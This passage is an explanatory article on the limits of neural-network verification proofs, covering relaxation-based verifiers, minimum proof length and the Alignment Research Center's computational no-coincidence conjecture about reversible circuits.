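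F = |u₁| + … + |u₂₁| − |u₁ + … + u₂₁|.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), this takes 44 neurons in one hidden layer. The claim is that F never exceeds 20.

Two cases are enough to prove that F is at most 20. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Then F = P + N − |P − N|, which is twice the smaller of P and N. Out of 21 inputs, either at most ten are positive or at most ten are negative. In both cases the smaller sum is at most 10, so F is at most 20.

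Suppose that a verifier splits on neuron states and bounds each case with the triangle relaxation. Until the verifier fixes the sign of uᵢ, the relaxation allows |uᵢ| to count as 1 even when uᵢ is 0. For instance, if the verifier has fixed ten inputs as positive and ten as negative, those inputs can cancel while the last one is 0, so the sum is 0 and the bound on F is still 21. The bound falls to 20 only when the verifier has fixed eleven inputs to the same sign. Splitting on the sign of the sum doesn't help, because the sum can be 0 on both sides of the split.

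Every branch therefore needs at least eleven splits, and the complete tree has C(22, 11) = 705,432 leaves. With 101 inputs, the tree would have about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves.

Learning clauses from closed branches doesn't reduce this number. The relaxation can rule out any sign pattern with eleven positive and ten negative inputs only because those particular eleven are positive. Each of the 352,716 ways to choose the eleven therefore needs its own closed branch. The same is true for eleven negative inputs, so the total is again 705,432. The short proof uses the number of positive inputs, which no clause about a few individual neurons can express.

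### Limits of relaxations

A tighter bound on each case can make splits unnecessary, but relaxing neurons one at a time limits how tight the bound can be. On inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation of the maximum network x + ReLU(y − x) gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the maximum is never more than 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that for every ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, even the tightest single-neuron relaxation is inexact on some box, so rewriting the network can't fix this completely.

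The limits are stricter for intervals. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval propagation can't prove. These theorems concern bounds from a single case. Splitting the inputs can avoid the limits, but it requires more cases.

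### Lookup tables and the shortest conceivable proof

For some networks, a proof cannot merge cases. One example is a network that stores an answer for every 20-bit string, where the answers are unrelated to one another. It has one neuron per string, which computes ReLU(k − 19), where k is the number of input bits that match that neuron's string. The neuron outputs 1 on its own string and 0 on all others, and its output weight holds the stored answer.

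Changing one stored answer changes the network's behaviour on a single input. A proof that skips a stored answer would be the same if that answer were wrong, so it can't count the network's output on that input as correct. The best possible bound therefore grows linearly with the number of stored answers the proof checks, along the same line as for proofs without understanding.

A proof that checks every stored answer has as many cases as there are inputs, but is still far shorter than brute force. Running the whole network on every input takes 2⁴⁰ neuron evaluations. Because only one neuron responds to each input, a proof can instead check each neuron once. Its length is then proportional to the number of parameters, which Gross told Filan is potentially the shortest proof one could aim for. In general, a proof can't leave out a weight, because that weight might be large enough to make every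 answer wrong. If the claim concerns an arbitrary dataset, the proof also has to check each data point.

The minimum is then about N + P steps for N data points and P parameters, while brute force takes about N·P. For the small story-writing model and 210 million tokens of text, taking P to be the 67 million multiplications in one run, the minimum would be about 50 million times shorter than brute force. No known proof with a useful bound comes close to the minimum. Even for the maximum-finding transformer, which has about 2¹³ weights, a proof of a 70.2% bound took 2²¹ operations.

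### Does generalisation guarantee short proofs?

Most networks are too small to be lookup tables. The transformer that finds the largest of twenty numbers has fewer than 10,000 weights but about 10³⁶ possible inputs. Gross pointed out that a network that generalises can't treat each input as a special case. He told Filan that sparse autoencoders and symmetries are both ways to find which differences between inputs don't matter, so that a proof can treat inputs that differ only in those ways as one case.

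The weak point of this argument is that tests of generalisation measure performance on typical inputs. A million random inputs without a failure are still consistent with an error rate of about three in a million, which for sequences of twenty numbers would mean 4 × 10³⁰ wrong answers. The network may treat the inputs it gets wrong quite differently from the rest, and a proof has to separate them from nearby inputs before it can count any of the nearby ones as correct.

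A network can also process every input in the same way without having a short proof. Gross stressed to Filan that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on all the data, which is different from compressing the network itself. An example from cryptography shows how large the difference can be. Suppose G is a small circuit that turns 100 bits into 200 bits that look random, y is a 200-bit string chosen at random, and a network gives the right answer on input x unless G(x) = y. The network has a short description because ReLU neurons can imitate logic gates.

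G has at most 2¹⁰⁰ different outputs among 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance that y is one of them is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The network therefore almost certainly generalises perfectly, giving the right answer on every input. Even so, if G scrambles well, nobody knows how to prove that it never outputs y without trying a large share of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Nothing about that network calls for an explanation, because we would expect G to miss y by chance. A property that would almost never arise by chance does call for one. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this idea as a precise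 conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If C shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

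The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a text π, such that

- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no π at all.

ARC suggests defining a random circuit as n² layers of n gates, with each gate chosen uniformly from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. The text π is meant to describe the structure that explains the property, though the formal statement doesn't require this.

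Checking property P directly takes 2²ⁿ runs of the circuit, so if the conjecture is true, checking with V takes far less computation. But V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is not a proof. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle bits matter now, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing n zeros at the end, so the circuit has the property with probability 1/e, or about 37%. The circuits that have it share no other structure that distinguishes them from the remaining 63%. V would therefore have to accept the unchanged first n bits as a sufficient reason, and it would often be wrong.

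If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Given an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If D(x) = 1 for some x, an input with that x and an all-zero z passes through unchanged, so the reversible circuit lacks property P. If D always outputs 0, an all-zero z always becomes all ones, so the reversible circuit has the property. Deciding property P is therefore coNP-hard. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that deciding whether two reversible circuits always agree is also hard.

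### Why reversible circuits

ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. Deep random circuits often have a constant output, so this is hardly a coincidence. A verifier could also do well by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without reading any explanation. Random reversible circuits seem to avoid the first problem, because researchers believe they behave like random shuffles. They also avoid the second, because finding a single output that ends in n zeros takes about 2ⁿ random inputs.

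The conjecture depends on this belief about random circuits. Hilton, also of ARC, wrote that if property P turned out not to be rare among them, a circuit having P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture. Hilton also wrote that some coincidences need no explanation. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten of them will occur without any special reason.

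### Arguments for and against

The main support for the conjecture is Gowers's intuition and the lack of known exceptions. Neyman, another ARC researcher, reported that in experiments on small reversible circuits, the ones with the property had very obvious structure. This is limited evidence, because an unexplained exception would be hard to recognise in a large circuit.

The informal notes *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle holds for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but should fail in general. The link with NP = coNP also suggests that it fails. Allowing V to make mistakes on 1% of random circuits may not help much, because the hard circuits are special constructions that a random draw would almost never produce, and V must still accept every circuit with the property.

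A specific circuit may not work as a counterexample to the conjecture, because a proof that it has property P might itself serve as the explanation. Neyman pointed out that a refutation could avoid this problem by showing that every verifier misses some circuit, without saying which. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they don't rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck.

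*amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* starts from a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without property P, and shows that this version implies much stronger ones under a plausible extra assumption.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is also a kind of coincidence, in that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. If the conjecture is false, ARC says, it may lose faith that such networks have explanations in its sense. A proof of the conjecture would not settle whether they do, since it would cover only one property of one kind of circuit. Even if an explanation exists, it might be hard to find. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can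 efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. The scrambled program could still have an explanation, such as the original program together with a record of the scrambling. ARC therefore hopes to collect explanations during training, as the structure forms.

### The state of the question in December 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had published a proof or a refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC says that its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

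A counterexample makes a different ARC conjecture very likely false. The conjecture strengthened the matching sampling principle, the idea that estimates from a network's structure can be as accurate as sampling for the same computation. The expected squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some structural estimate always keeps the corresponding sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. A complete disproof may need an assumption about computational hardness.

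The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle itself, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only slight evidence against ARC's deeper conjectures. They had spent about a person-year on the problem and now consider that a mistake, because they could have predicted AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving it. The no-coincidence conjecture is just as formal, so AI systems may be able to refute it if it is false. If it is true and ARC is right about the axioms, AI systems will never prove it.
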